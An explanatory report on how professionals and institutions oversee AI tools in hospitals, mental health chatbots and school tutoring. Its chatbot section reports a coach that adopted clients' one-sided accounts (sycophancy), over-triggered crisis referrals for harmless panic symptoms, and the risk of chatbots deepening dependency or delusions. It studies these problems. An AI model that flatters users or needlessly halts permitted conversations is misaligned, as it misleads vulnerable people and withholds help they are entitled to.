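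Small hospitals have few patients as well as little money. Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals had a combined 11,215 encounters during the five-and-a-half-month silent test, and only 19 cases met the strictest definition of sepsis. A hospital of that size can't tell from its own records whether a sepsis model works, however good its committee is.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier, mostly to write notes from recorded consultations. The AHA (2025) survey form also asked about local testing of generative AI, but the paper reports only on adoption. Note-writing tools are harder to test than a sepsis score because someone has to compare the note with what the patient said. According to *CCM and KLAS Research Report*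 (Pennic, August 2026), 93% of health systems were deploying AI, but fewer than half had a dedicated data environment for testing it.

### Certification by the Joint Commission

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, a non-profit that accredits most American hospitals, tried to set a common standard by publishing guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group that includes health systems and technology companies. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*, the guidance recommends that hospitals ask vendors how they validated a tool and whether they can validate it locally, and that hospitals name the people responsible for monitoring it.

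The Joint Commission (2026) turned this guidance into a voluntary certification on 1 June. It covers governance, data management, bias, monitoring and training. It doesn't certify individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*, so a certified hospital could still be running a poor sepsis model, although it should have a process for finding out. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), New Jersey's largest health network, became the first to qualify. A voluntary scheme will probably attract more hospitals in large networks than small independent ones, which need the help more.

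The guidance also recommends that hospitals report AI safety events confidentially to independent bodies (*New guidance on responsible use of AI*, 2026). If many hospitals did so, a hospital's committee could learn about a fault before it harmed anyone there.

### England's clinical safety officers

In England, two health service standards make clinical safety officers, who are registered clinicians, responsible for part of this work. DCB0129 covers the manufacturer's officer, and DCB0160 covers the officer at the organisation that uses the system.

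Each officer oversees a hazard log, a running list of the ways the system could harm a patient. For example, a chatbot that advises on medication might fail to warn a patient on warfarin about ibuprofen. The log would give a likely cause, such as an incomplete drug list, and rate how severe and how probable the harm is. It would also record what the company has done about the hazard and how much risk remains. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires the log to cover each hazard from detection to monitoring and to include a record of every update.

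The safety case report sets out the argument, based on the log and other evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025) explains that the manufacturer must give this report to the organisation receiving the system. The hospital then does its own assessment, because some hazards are local. For instance, the manufacturer may have assumed that a pharmacist reads every reply, but the hospital may have none on duty at night.

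English hospitals therefore receive safety information that American committees often have to negotiate for. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Epic promised to keep giving customers documentation about its AI after a federal rule removed some disclosure requirements. This helps, but the promise is voluntary and Epic could withdraw it.

The English standards are weaker once a system is in use. The current versions date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that 11 focus groups in 2025 wanted them to cover AI governance and to strengthen monitoring after a system goes live. The groups also thought the means of enforcing the standards were insufficient. At present, health bodies need only "have regard to" them. Legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to bind both health bodies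 and IT suppliers. NHS England's public consultation on the revision, *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026.

The standards also don't specify which country the officer must be registered in. Safehand says that NHS England has accepted registration abroad. British regulators may then have no power to discipline the clinician responsible for a product's safety case, which would remove much of the point of requiring a licence.

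### Radiology's shared registry

An American committee and an English safety officer each see only one site. To address this, the American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional association, launched Assess-AI in November 2024, a registry that collects results from AI tools at many radiology practices (ACR, 2024). According to the ICE Community, the registry covers tools including those that look for bleeding in the brain, blood clots in the lungs and collapsed lungs.

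When a tool reads a scan, the registry collects the tool's result, details of the patient and the examination, and information from the radiologist's report. It tracks how often the tool and the radiologist agree. ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* explain that the registry also records the scanner, the imaging protocol and the software version, and compares each site with national benchmarks and similar facilities.

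These details help a practice find the cause of a change. A drop in agreement at one hospital just after it replaces a scanner is probably due to the scanner. If agreement falls at every site that installed the same software update, the vendor is more likely to be at fault.

Pooling also reveals changes that are too small for one site to detect. Suppose a tool that used to miss 5% of brain bleeds starts to miss 8%. A hospital with 100 bleeds a year would expect eight misses instead of five, but it would see eight or more about one year in eight even if the tool had not changed. Across 40 such hospitals, yearly misses would rise from about 200 to 320, far too large an increase to be chance.

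The registry relies on clinicians' agreement with the AI, as Utah did with Doctronic, so automation bias could make a bad tool look good at every site. To correct for this, the ACR would need some scans that radiologists read without seeing the AI's result, or later evidence of what was wrong with the patients.

### Power inside the hospital

Hospital committees meet two of the five tests better than licensing boards do. They have the authority to switch a tool off locally, and they have access to patients' records, including what happened after the AI gave its advice. They can't make the vendor fix the product, though a vendor would find it hard to ignore a registry showing the same fault at 40 hospitals. The ACR can't order a hospital or a vendor to do anything.

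Independence is harder to judge. Committee members usually work for the hospital that bought the tool, and may have to tell the executive who signed the contract that it was a mistake. The manufacturer's safety officer in England has a harder position, because her employer earns nothing from a product she won't approve, and her registration doesn't protect her job. Chang and colleagues asked hospitals who was accountable for evaluating AI, but not whether those people had ever stopped a tool that management wanted to keep. Examples of that would be much better evidence of independence.

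Clinical committees' competence and capacity to monitor AI vary widely between hospitals. A committee needs clinicians to decide which errors matter and statisticians to measure them, and many independent hospitals have few statisticians. Each AI tool a hospital buys also adds to the work. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals using AI applied it to an average of about nine of the 16 purposes in the survey. If a committee had one tool for each of those nine purposes and reviewed one a month, it would review each tool every nine months, and the vendor might update the tool several times between reviews.

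## Can psychologists and therapists supervise chatbots?

Psychotherapists have long overseen one another's work through clinical supervision. A trainee, and in some countries a fully qualified therapist, regularly takes her cases to a more experienced colleague, who questions how she is handling them. Some people who want to make mental health chatbots safer propose something similar for AI.

### Supervision, confidentiality and the duty to protect

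A therapist's supervisor rarely sits in on the therapy. She listens to recordings or to the therapist's own account, and looks for problems that develop slowly, such as a therapist spending six weeks agreeing with a client that his wife is to blame for everything. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) argues that even the most capable clinicians need supervision, because no amount of skill fully replaces an outside view. *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (Cooper, Ardalan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the psychotherapy division of the American Psychological Association (APA), adds that supervisors need training beyond their clinical experience. It also lists gatekeeping as a supervisory skill, since a supervisor may have to keep an unsuitable trainee out of the profession.

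A chatbot is in one respect easier to supervise than a human therapist, because its conversations leave a complete transcript. A therapist's supervisor often depends on what the therapist chooses to mention.

Therapists must also keep what clients tell them confidential, with a few exceptions. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. In 1969 a student at Berkeley told a university psychologist that he planned to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later.

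The court held that a therapist has a duty to protect if she determines, or by her profession's standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else. She must then take reasonable care to protect that person, which may mean warning them or calling the police. Most American states now have some version of this duty, though some states permit a warning but don't require one.

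Without a therapist in the conversation, somebody could still supervise the chatbot from its transcripts. Confidentiality is less secure, because American health privacy law covers clinics, insurers and their contractors, but usually not a company that offers a chatbot directly to the public. Such a company writes its own privacy terms. The duty to protect is the hardest to transfer to chatbots. The court that established this duty based it on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and a man who tells a general chatbot that he wants to hurt his ex-wife is not talking to a therapist. The duty also depends on a trained person judging whether he means it.

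### A coach between therapy sessions

Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with more than 25,000 licensed clinicians, avoids part of this problem by offering its chatbot to people who already have a therapist. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company oversaw 352,649 conversations over about ten months. The company decided against human review of every output, because people watching for rare errors struggle to stay attentive for more than half an hour.

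The company first limited what the chatbot may do. Licensed psychologists wrote instructions for it to act as a coach who helps clients reflect and practise skills between sessions. It may not diagnose, recommend medication, change a treatment plan, guide a client through trauma or handle a crisis, and it refers these matters to the therapist. The company tests new versions in simulated conversations. In one, a client asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that he is taking more medication than prescribed.

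Coaching is hard to separate from therapy, however. The paper includes a mock conversation in which a coach asks a student who dreads getting a B what that grade would mean about them. The automated evaluator praised this question as cognitive restructuring, a standard technique of cognitive behavioural therapy. The distinction also matters legally, since states such as Illinois and Nevada restrict AI therapy.

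Each message the client sends the coach goes to two language models at once. One writes the coach's reply, and the other only assesses risk, looking for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, violence from a partner or a medical emergency. If the concern is mild, the coach asks whether the client is safe and suggests sources of help. If it is serious, the system pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line number and notifies the treating therapist.

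The therapist has more authority over the coach than most clinicians have over an AI product. She can read her clients' conversations with it, decide whether a client gets access back after a pause, and switch it off for one client or for all of them.

The paper's list of risks does not explicitly include threats against other people, as in the Tarasoff case, though a broader category of "potential danger" may cover them. An alert about such a threat could trigger the therapist's duty to protect the person threatened by making her aware of the danger. Even without an alert, a court might ask whether she should have noticed the threat, because she can read every conversation.

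After each conversation, another language model scores it for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Psychologists and clinical social workers then read some of the conversations, giving priority to those that set off a safety alert. They also read a larger share of the low-scoring and unusually long ones, and a random sample of the rest.

### Two problems the reviewers found

The clinicians noticed that the system was sending people to crisis services when they described symptoms of panic but were in no danger. This interrupted clients needlessly, and a client interrupted once may be less open the next time. The company changed the alert threshold, and Scult and colleagues report that false alarms then fell while the system still detected genuine concerns.

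The clinicians also found that when clients described their quarrels, the coach too readily accepted their account of the other person and did little to help them examine their own part. AI researchers call this tendency sycophancy. The company traced some of it to the coach's memory. As a client's version of events built up over many turns, the coach increasingly adopted it. The company reduced how much earlier conversation the model could draw on, and its sycophancy scores improved.

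The clinicians who reviewed the chatbot's conversations did much what a human supervisor does for a therapist who has spent six weeks agreeing with her client. Clients were unlikely to complain that the chatbot agreed with them, and a therapist who read only one such conversation might have thought it was a single lapse. The clinicians could see a pattern because they read conversations from many clients. They also worked with engineers who could change the product, whereas hospital committees usually have to ask a vendor to do that.

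### What the paper leaves out

Scult and colleagues report that clients' language became more hopeful in 61.9% of conversations, and that clients sounded readier to act in 64.9%. A language model made these ratings. A coach that flattered its clients would probably make them sound more hopeful too. The paper does not measure whether anyone's depression or anxiety improved, and it has no comparison group. It also does not report how many alerts the system sent, how many conversations clinicians read, or how many dangerous conversations the system missed.

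Automated scoring could miss most low-quality conversations, even though reviewers confirmed low quality about four times as often in the conversations it flagged as in the others. If the scoring flagged 10% of conversations, for example, those would include only about 31% of the low-quality ones. The other 69% would be among the conversations that clinicians seldom read.

Three of the paper's five authors work for Grow Therapy, including the one who drafted it. A fourth advises the company and the fifth collaborates with it on research. Their access to the system let them describe it in detail, but independent researchers should check the claim that it produces fewer false alarms without being less safe.

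### Staff who watched every conversation

A research team at Dartmouth went further than Grow Therapy and tested a chatbot, Therabot, as a treatment in its own right. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half could use Therabot immediately, and the rest went on a waiting list. Symptoms fell significantly more in the Therabot group after both four and eight weeks. *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* (Hepburn) gives the reductions after four weeks as roughly 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating disorders.

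Trained clinicians and researchers read Therabot's replies and contacted participants to correct any inappropriate ones. A separate model checked for signs of a crisis. When it detected any, a button with links to emergency services flashed on the screen, and a staff member called or texted the participant. Therabot continued the conversation, even if the participant refused other help. Nicholas Jacobson, a psychologist on the team, told Hepburn that shutting the conversation down could have serious consequences. Grow Therapy's system does pause the conversation, and neither study tested which response is safer.

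Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct a bad reply, for example one that gave medical advice. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff intervened very roughly once per 1,000 messages. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a 2026 review, rates this as the most rigorous human oversight of any chatbot it covers. Most of the other studies reported no human monitoring.

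However, participants received the replies before staff corrected them, so this was not strictly review of every output. Someone who got bad medical advice could have acted on it before the correction. The count of 13 also includes only the errors that staff noticed. Staff monitored everyone who used the chatbot, so the trial can't show how safe Therabot would be without them.

Smaller pilots have reported even less work for supervisors. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants set off a safety alert. Clinicians promptly reviewed every alert and found that none required a phone call. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, therapists could monitor a chatbot used alongside group therapy, and it raised no alerts. But the first pilot excluded people at acute risk, such as those with suicidal thoughts, so its light workload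 is little evidence of how much work supervisors would have with the patients who most need them.

Timing is another difficulty. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) notes that people used Therabot more at times associated with feeling unwell, such as the middle of the night. A research team can arrange cover for an eight-week trial, but Grow Therapy's alerts go to the therapist's online portal, where she may not see one until morning. Scult and colleagues don't report how quickly therapists responded.

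### What psychology's own bodies advise

The American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional association for American psychologists, has no formal guidelines on AI, according to Cooper and colleagues. It issued two shorter documents in 2025. One is ethical guidance for practitioners, which says that they remain accountable however sophisticated the tool is. The other is the *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), which covers products that people use on their own.

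The APA's advisory tells the public not to replace a therapist with a chatbot, though a chatbot may be a useful addition to therapy. It recommends that clinicians ask patients whether they use one and discuss the advice it gave them. It also says developers of mental health products should commission independent audits before release. After release, people should keep auditing a representative sample of conversations, which the APA calls "the only scalable way to monitor systemic risks". Grow Therapy's random sampling partly meets this recommendation, although its own staff run the process. The APA wants psychologists involved throughout development, but it can't force developers to follow any of these recommendations.

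Psychology boards, like medical boards, can enforce standards only against licence holders. *AI in Psychological Practice*, from the association of American and Canadian psychology boards (ASPPB), advises boards handling a complaint to ask whether the psychologist critically evaluated the AI's output. But ASPPB concedes that boards have little agreement on what counts as sufficient checking. A therapist whose clients use Grow Therapy's coach would therefore struggle to find out from her board how many of their conversations with it she should read. The Australian Psychological Society also holds psychologists fully responsible for any AI output in their services.

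The American Psychological Association is revising its ethics code, and its task force was still presenting a draft in August 2026, according to the association's *Ethics Committee Presents*. The version released for public comment covers psychologists' work on AI and digital treatments. If the final code keeps that wording, it would apply to psychologists who write a chatbot's instructions as well as those who use the chatbot with clients.

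### The alignment plausibility proposal

Williams and colleagues want regulators to require the developer of a health chatbot to demonstrate "alignment plausibility", meaning that the system's values, training and oversight together make good outcomes likely. The requirement is modelled on biological plausibility: a company seeking approval for a medical product usually has to explain why the product should work. The maker of a cuffless blood pressure monitor, for instance, might show how the light signal the device measures tracks blood flow.

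The values would come from the ethical codes and methods of therapists, which put long-term wellbeing ahead of immediate reassurance and independence ahead of reliance on the therapist. AI companies already publish principles for their models, but Williams and colleagues consider these too general to produce good clinical behaviour. A clinical version might require a chatbot to withhold reassurance that would help an anxious person keep avoiding what they fear. Professions would write it with people who have experienced mental illness, and it would allow for different schools of therapy and different cultures.

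The developer would then train the model towards those values. In one common method, constitutional AI, a language model judges which of two replies better fits a set of written principles, and the developer trains the chatbot to give replies like the preferred ones. Williams and colleagues worry that the judging model may share the chatbot's tendency to please users, in which case AI is in effect supervising itself. They would have clinicians help rate the replies and would reward the chatbot for disagreeing with users when a good therapist would.

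The model for this oversight is clinical supervision. Suppose a lonely woman asks a chatbot for comfort every night, gets a kind answer each time, and after three months has stopped calling her friends. Or suppose a man believes his neighbours are spying on him, and a sympathetic reply each evening makes him a little more certain. A filter that checks single messages for talk of suicide would flag neither case. A supervisor would have to follow the same person over weeks or months, look for growing dependency or strengthening delusions, and report any harm as doctors report the side effects of a drug. Williams and colleagues say such monitoring is still rare.

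Grow Therapy's system has some of these elements, since clinicians wrote its rules and their reviews led to changes. But the company describes adjusting only the coach's instructions, alert thresholds and memory, and doesn't mention retraining the underlying model. It also reduced the coach's sycophancy, or tendency to adopt a client's view, by cutting the coach's history. A supervisor needs that history to notice a growing delusion, so supervisors may need a longer memory than the chatbot.

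The proposal is untested, and its worked example is a fictional product called TheraGPT. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the science of measuring a model's values is far less mature than the physiology behind biological plausibility. They hope an ambitious standard would push developers to build the missing measurement tools. It might, but developers would largely choose their own measures and could pick ones that are easy to do well on.

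A medical product also needs more than a good explanation. Many drugs with a plausible mechanism fail in clinical trials. Williams and colleagues ask for evidence that a chatbot conforms to its stated values, but it could conform perfectly and leave people no less depressed. Researchers have likewise produced little strong evidence that supervising human therapists improves their patients' outcomes. Regulators would therefore also need trials like Therabot's, preferably with a stronger comparison than a waiting list.

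### Chatbots with no treating clinician

Surveys cited by Williams and colleagues suggest that about half of language-model users with an ongoing mental health condition turn to these models for help. Many of them use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, where there is no one to carry out most of Grow Therapy's safeguards. For example, there is no treating therapist to receive an alert. The chatbot's company can display a crisis line or employ its own clinicians, but those clinicians would not know the user's history or have a relationship with him.

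Therapists mostly learn about chatbot conversations from their patients. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that more than three-quarters of surveyed psychologists said patients discussed AI in therapy. epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026) adds that 36% reported dependence on a chatbot among their patients, and 15% reported distorted thinking or delusions. Only 6.3% of the psychologists invited took part, and those with worrying cases may have been more likely to respond. A therapist who hears about these conversations can help the patient use the chatbot differently, but can't read them unless the patient shares them. People without a therapist don't get this help.

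No profession can inspect chatbot companies' records, and there are good reasons to be careful about allowing it. To detect dependency, a reviewer would have to link one person's conversations over several months, and that may be the most private record the person has. The APA's advisory warns that such data can leak or help companies profile users. Users can also delete their history or split their conversations among several chatbots, so that no single company would see the pattern.

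Alignment plausibility could still apply, because it puts the burden on the developer and doesn't require a treating therapist. Williams and colleagues report that Australia's medical device regulator requires developers of general-purpose AI either to stop people from seeking health support through their products or to show that the products are safe for it. Showing safety is difficult for a general chatbot. Williams and colleagues would have a developer make its case for a defined health use and a defined population, but the same chatbot may help a teenager with both algebra homework and a panic attack.

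OpenAI announced in August that it was working with the APA on AI and young people (*Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI*, 2026). This lets psychologists advise the company but gives them no legal power over ChatGPT. To supervise a general-purpose chatbot, they would need samples of real conversations with the names removed, including some that follow consenting users for months. They would also need a regulator that could make the company act on what they found.

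## Can teachers supervise AI tutors?

A pupil who uses an AI tutor in class has a professional in the room, unlike most people who confide in a chatbot. Her teacher sees her several times a week, knows what she could do last month and sets tests that show what she has learned. But teachers have less demanding legal duties when they teach than doctors have when they treat patients, and a teaching licence gives them little say over the software.

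### Safety and bad teaching

Schools owe pupils a duty of care. The California Supreme Court has long held that a school district must supervise pupils with reasonable care and may be liable for injuries if it doesn't. A school that gave 12-year-olds a chatbot that encouraged self-harm could probably face a claim on this basis.

American courts have refused to extend the duty to teaching itself. In the leading case, an 18-year-old who had spent 12 years in San Francisco's schools graduated, according to his complaint, with the reading ability of a fifth-grader. He sued the district for missing his reading difficulties and moving him up anyway. A California appeals court rejected the claim in 1976. Rattigan wrote in the court's opinion, *Peter W. v. San Francisco Unified Sch. Dist.*, that "classroom methodology affords no readily acceptable standards of care, or cause, or injury". Experts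 disagree about how to teach, and a child's reading also depends on health, family and other things outside school. The court also feared that countless claims would overwhelm schools already short of money. Courts elsewhere have since rejected nearly all such claims, which lawyers call educational malpractice.

A teacher who leaves her class with a program that teaches fractions badly has no legal standard of care to meet, unlike a doctor who approves a chatbot's advice. The court's reasoning is a little weaker for AI tutors, because software can record every lesson and researchers can compare thousands of pupils who use it with thousands who don't. But this comparison gives only an average effect, so one pupil would still struggle to prove that the tutor caused his poor results.

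Licensing bodies don't fill this gap. In the United States, they decide who may teach and mainly discipline misconduct, such as abusing a pupil or helping a class cheat in an exam. They usually leave poor teaching for the employer to deal with. Schools and districts choose the software, though sometimes a government makes much of that choice for them. Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026) reports, for example, that the UK government picked six companies in June for its plan to bring AI tutors into schools.

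### Scotland's teaching council

Scotland has a stronger professional body for teachers than most places. The General Teaching Council for Scotland (GTC Scotland) is an independent regulator that registers teachers and sets their standards. Its standards include a benchmark for competence (GTC Scotland, 2026), so the council could in principle ask whether a teacher used AI competently. It also has a procedure for deciding whether someone is fit to teach.

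But like most licensing boards, the council has power only over the people it registers. GTC Scotland's *Engaging online, AI and expression of views* (2026) treats AI as a matter of teachers' own professional conduct. Advice on using AI in schools comes from the Scottish Government, which wrote it with the EIS, a teachers' union. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in schools* gives weight to teachers' judgement but is not statutory. According to Computer Weekly, the government admits that teachers have so far had to work AI out for themselves and calls this a "considerable risk".

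### Teachers who checked every message

The most detailed test of teachers checking an AI tutor took place in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports on 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 who used Eedi, a maths platform. Eedi's multiple-choice questions link each wrong answer to a common misconception, so the platform can identify a likely reason for a pupil's mistake.

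The researchers assigned 91 pupils to receive a pre-written hint after a mistake and 74 to receive tutoring by text chat. They randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or to LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor read every message LearnLM drafted, then approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw it. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers, which in Britain is roughly equivalent to holding a licence. But they worked remotely and on call, and were not the pupils' own teachers, who had a class to run.

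The tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, and 76.4% with at most two characters edited, usually to remove an emoji. A review after the trial found no harmful content and five factual errors. In one, LearnLM told a pupil that he had answered "certain" when he had answered "impossible". But the reviewers looked for errors only among drafts that a tutor had changed. They would have missed any false statement in a draft that a tutor approved unchanged, so the trial doesn't show what share of errors the tutors caught.

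Most of the edits had little to do with mathematical accuracy. Human tutors changed the pace in 44.3% of them, typically because LearnLM's draft kept asking questions after the pupil had found the answer and lost patience. Another 19.5% adjusted the tone. An engineer checking the maths would probably have approved many of these drafts, so the edits are fairly good evidence that teaching experience helps a reviewer.

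| Share of pupils who succeeded | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, checked by a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| On any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| On the first question of the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

LearnLM, with tutors checking it, did about as well as the human tutors on the first two measures. Its lead of 5.5 percentage points on the next topic is less certain, since the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4. No pupil used LearnLM without a tutor checking it, so the trial can't show whether the tutors' edits improved learning.

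The checking also used up most of the possible savings. In a small simulation after the trial, tutors managed an average of 3.5 chats at once with LearnLM's drafts and 2.3 without, but each chat took longer with the drafts. The researchers estimate that a tutor's output would rise from about 35 to 41 chats an hour and the cost per chat would fall by 14%, from £1.00 to £0.86. That saving would make little difference to a school that can't afford human tutors. LearnLM itself accounted for less than half a penny of the £0.86.

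### Trials with lighter supervision

Eedi's *Launched* describes a second trial with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in which 1,525 pupils receive 12 weeks of tutoring and a human tutor again reviews every AI message. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) makes an independent standardised test the main outcome, which is an improvement on the first trial. But as in the first trial, no group uses the AI without a human checking its messages.

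A third Eedi trial, in 28 UK schools, began in September 2026 and runs until June 2027. *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) describes an AI that opens a conversation after a wrong answer and a human tutor who joins when a pupil asks for help. This saves tutors' time, but pupils must realise they need help, and a pupil who has just received a confident wrong explanation may not.

Google has tested lighter supervision in Sierra Leone, where pupils used its Gemini chatbot directly in lessons and nobody approved the replies. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 pupils in 48 classes. Half of the classes used Gemini in about half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. After five to six hours of training, teachers set each lesson's objectives and wrote opening prompts. Pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and the teacher then led a discussion of what they had learned.

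Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than pupils in ordinary lessons, roughly enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The result shows that pupils can benefit when teachers supervise the lesson as a whole. It doesn't prove that checking the AI's messages is unnecessary, because there was no comparison with classes that used checked AI.

However, stronger pupils benefited more. Google estimates that a pupil who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06. A teacher watching a room of busy, enthusiastic pupils could easily miss this, and checking Gemini's answers for mistakes would not reveal it.

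Teachers can also have a much smaller role, one that doesn't require a teaching licence. In a 2023 trial in Ghana, pupils worked alone with an AI maths tutor called Rori for two half-hour sessions a week. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (2024) reports that teachers were in the room to help with technical problems.

### What teachers can see and change

Eedi gives the class teacher a dashboard that shows which misconceptions are common in her class and which each pupil has, along with data on effort and proficiency. In the current trial, she also gets emails that summarise the platform's findings and suggest teaching tips. This helps her plan her next lesson. But she can't tell from a record of a pupil's wrong answers whether the AI explained the topic well.

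Teachers can often control what the AI teaches. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that Goblins, a maths website with an AI tutor, lets teachers choose problems for particular pupils and upload their own. Changing how an AI teaches is harder. *PIVOT* (2026) points out that a tutor can give unhelpful replies even when its written instructions stay the same. In the study, people with experience of teaching maths tried controls that adjust the tutor's behaviour directly. Such a control might have let the human tutors supervising LearnLM tell it once to stop questioning a bored pupil, instead of rewriting message after message.

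None of this covers a pupil who asks a general-purpose chatbot for help at home. According to figures cited in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), college-age users send nearly half of ChatGPT's messages, and more than a quarter of those messages concern learning. If younger pupils also use chatbots for homework, their teachers see only the work they hand in.

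### One teacher and thirty conversations

Even in class, a teacher can't follow every conversation. If 30 pupils were chatting at once, a school would need about nine tutors to check their messages at the rate in Eedi's simulation. A teacher would have to read them after school instead.

In Sierra Leone, the Gemini classes had about 36 pupils each, and because pupils shared devices, about 18 conversations could run at once. Each class produced about 4,700 messages, or nearly 600 a week. AI may free some of the teacher's time for reading them. The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* reports a trial with 464 teachers in which a planning tool saved about 49 minutes a week. If a teacher spent all of that time reading one class's messages, she would have about five seconds for each, while a secondary teacher with five such classes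 would have about one.

So teachers will have to rely on review by exception, as Grow Therapy's clinicians do.

### Correct answers and lasting learning

An AI tutor can be accurate and still teach badly. *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, from Cambridge University Press & Assessment, describes a study published on 1 December that found AI maths tutoring fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. In *StudentBench* (2026), however, AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material from the GRE. But the GRE is an exam for graduate school applicants, who are probably more motivated than most 13-year-olds.

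A teacher can also be misled by her pupils' work. Eedi's account of its second trial cites Bastani and colleagues (2025), who found that pupils did better while they had an unrestricted AI tutor, but once it was taken away they did worse than pupils who had never had one. Contractor and Reyes found something similar in part of their experiment, in which 211 undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay. Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an immediate test and 3.9 points higher a week later. But those who had mostly let the AI write for them handed in better essays at first, then lost that advantage a week later, when everyone wrote unaided. A teacher who marked only the first essay would have thought these students were doing well. Only 9% of the AI users fell into this group, so the finding is tentative.

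Some effects take months to appear. In the autumn of 2025, the University of Maryland randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add an AI assistant to their courses for a semester, while the other 15 taught the same courses without it. Barshay reports that the assistant reduced students' engagement and hurt their grades. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) describes a larger trial with the opposite result, in which instructors first wrote a plan for how each course would use AI and why it should help. The trial measured learning in 44 classes with 4,768 students, leaving out classes whose assessments students could have completed with AI. The instructors' planning may explain the better result, though the two trials differed in other ways.

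Both trials took place in universities, where instructors don't need a teaching licence. There is little evidence from schools. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) examined more than 800 papers for *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* and found only 20 with strong causal evidence, much of it on short-term effects. None of the 20 measured effects on American schoolchildren. Goblins has since run for a full school year with 6,000 pupils in Arizona. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in maths than similar pupils who did less. But as Barshay points out, they may simply have been more motivated.

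Teachers can easily watch for these effects, because they can set a test without AI whenever they like. A therapist has no equally simple way to find out whether a client is coping better without the chatbot. But if a whole class makes slow progress, its teacher can't tell whether the AI is the cause, because she doesn't know how the class would have done without it. A school district could find out by introducing a tutor in some schools a year before the others and comparing their results.

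### What the unions and UNESCO want

Teachers' organisations want more control than a dashboard gives them. Education International, a global federation representing more than 33 million education employees (Doucet, *Teaching, AI, and the Human Core of Education*, 2026), puts the relationship between teacher and pupil first in *Education unions demand a human centred AI* (2026). In Scotland, the general secretary of the Educational Institute of Scotland (EIS) told the Scottish Government that AI must never replace teachers' professional judgement. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, recommended in 2023 a minimum age of 13 for using generative AI in class and called for teacher training.

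The American Federation of Teachers, a large US union, set out its demands in July 2026 in *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. It opposes AI that pupils use directly in elementary schools and calls for strict limits on it elsewhere. It also wants a legally enforceable right to bargain over how schools evaluate, buy and monitor AI, and protection for staff who refuse unsafe or untested systems. The union promotes its own training academy, which AI companies help to fund.

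Collective bargaining could give teachers some of the authority that their licences don't. A union contract could require a district to consult teachers before it buys an AI tutor, let them see the tutor's records and pay them for the hours they spend reading its conversations. The contract wouldn't bind the developer, but a large district can put the same terms into its own contract with the developer. In North Carolina, where state law forbids public employers to sign contracts with unions, teachers would have to get these rights some other way.

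## Who is liable when a professional supervises an AI system?

A pupil taught badly by an AI tutor has almost no claim in an American court, but a patient injured by an AI system can sue. If a professional was supervising the system, the patient has to decide whether to sue the professional, the professional's employer, the company that built the system, or all three.

### Negligence, employers and products

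To win a negligence claim, a patient must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and thereby injured them. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, explain that countries differ in who judges this. In America, lay juries choose between the experts each side hires, while German courts rely heavily on an independent, court-appointed expert.

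An employer generally has to pay for its employees' negligence at work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. This rule doesn't normally cover independent contractors, and many doctors in American hospitals are contractors. But a hospital can itself be negligent, for example by giving a doctor more work than anyone could do safely.

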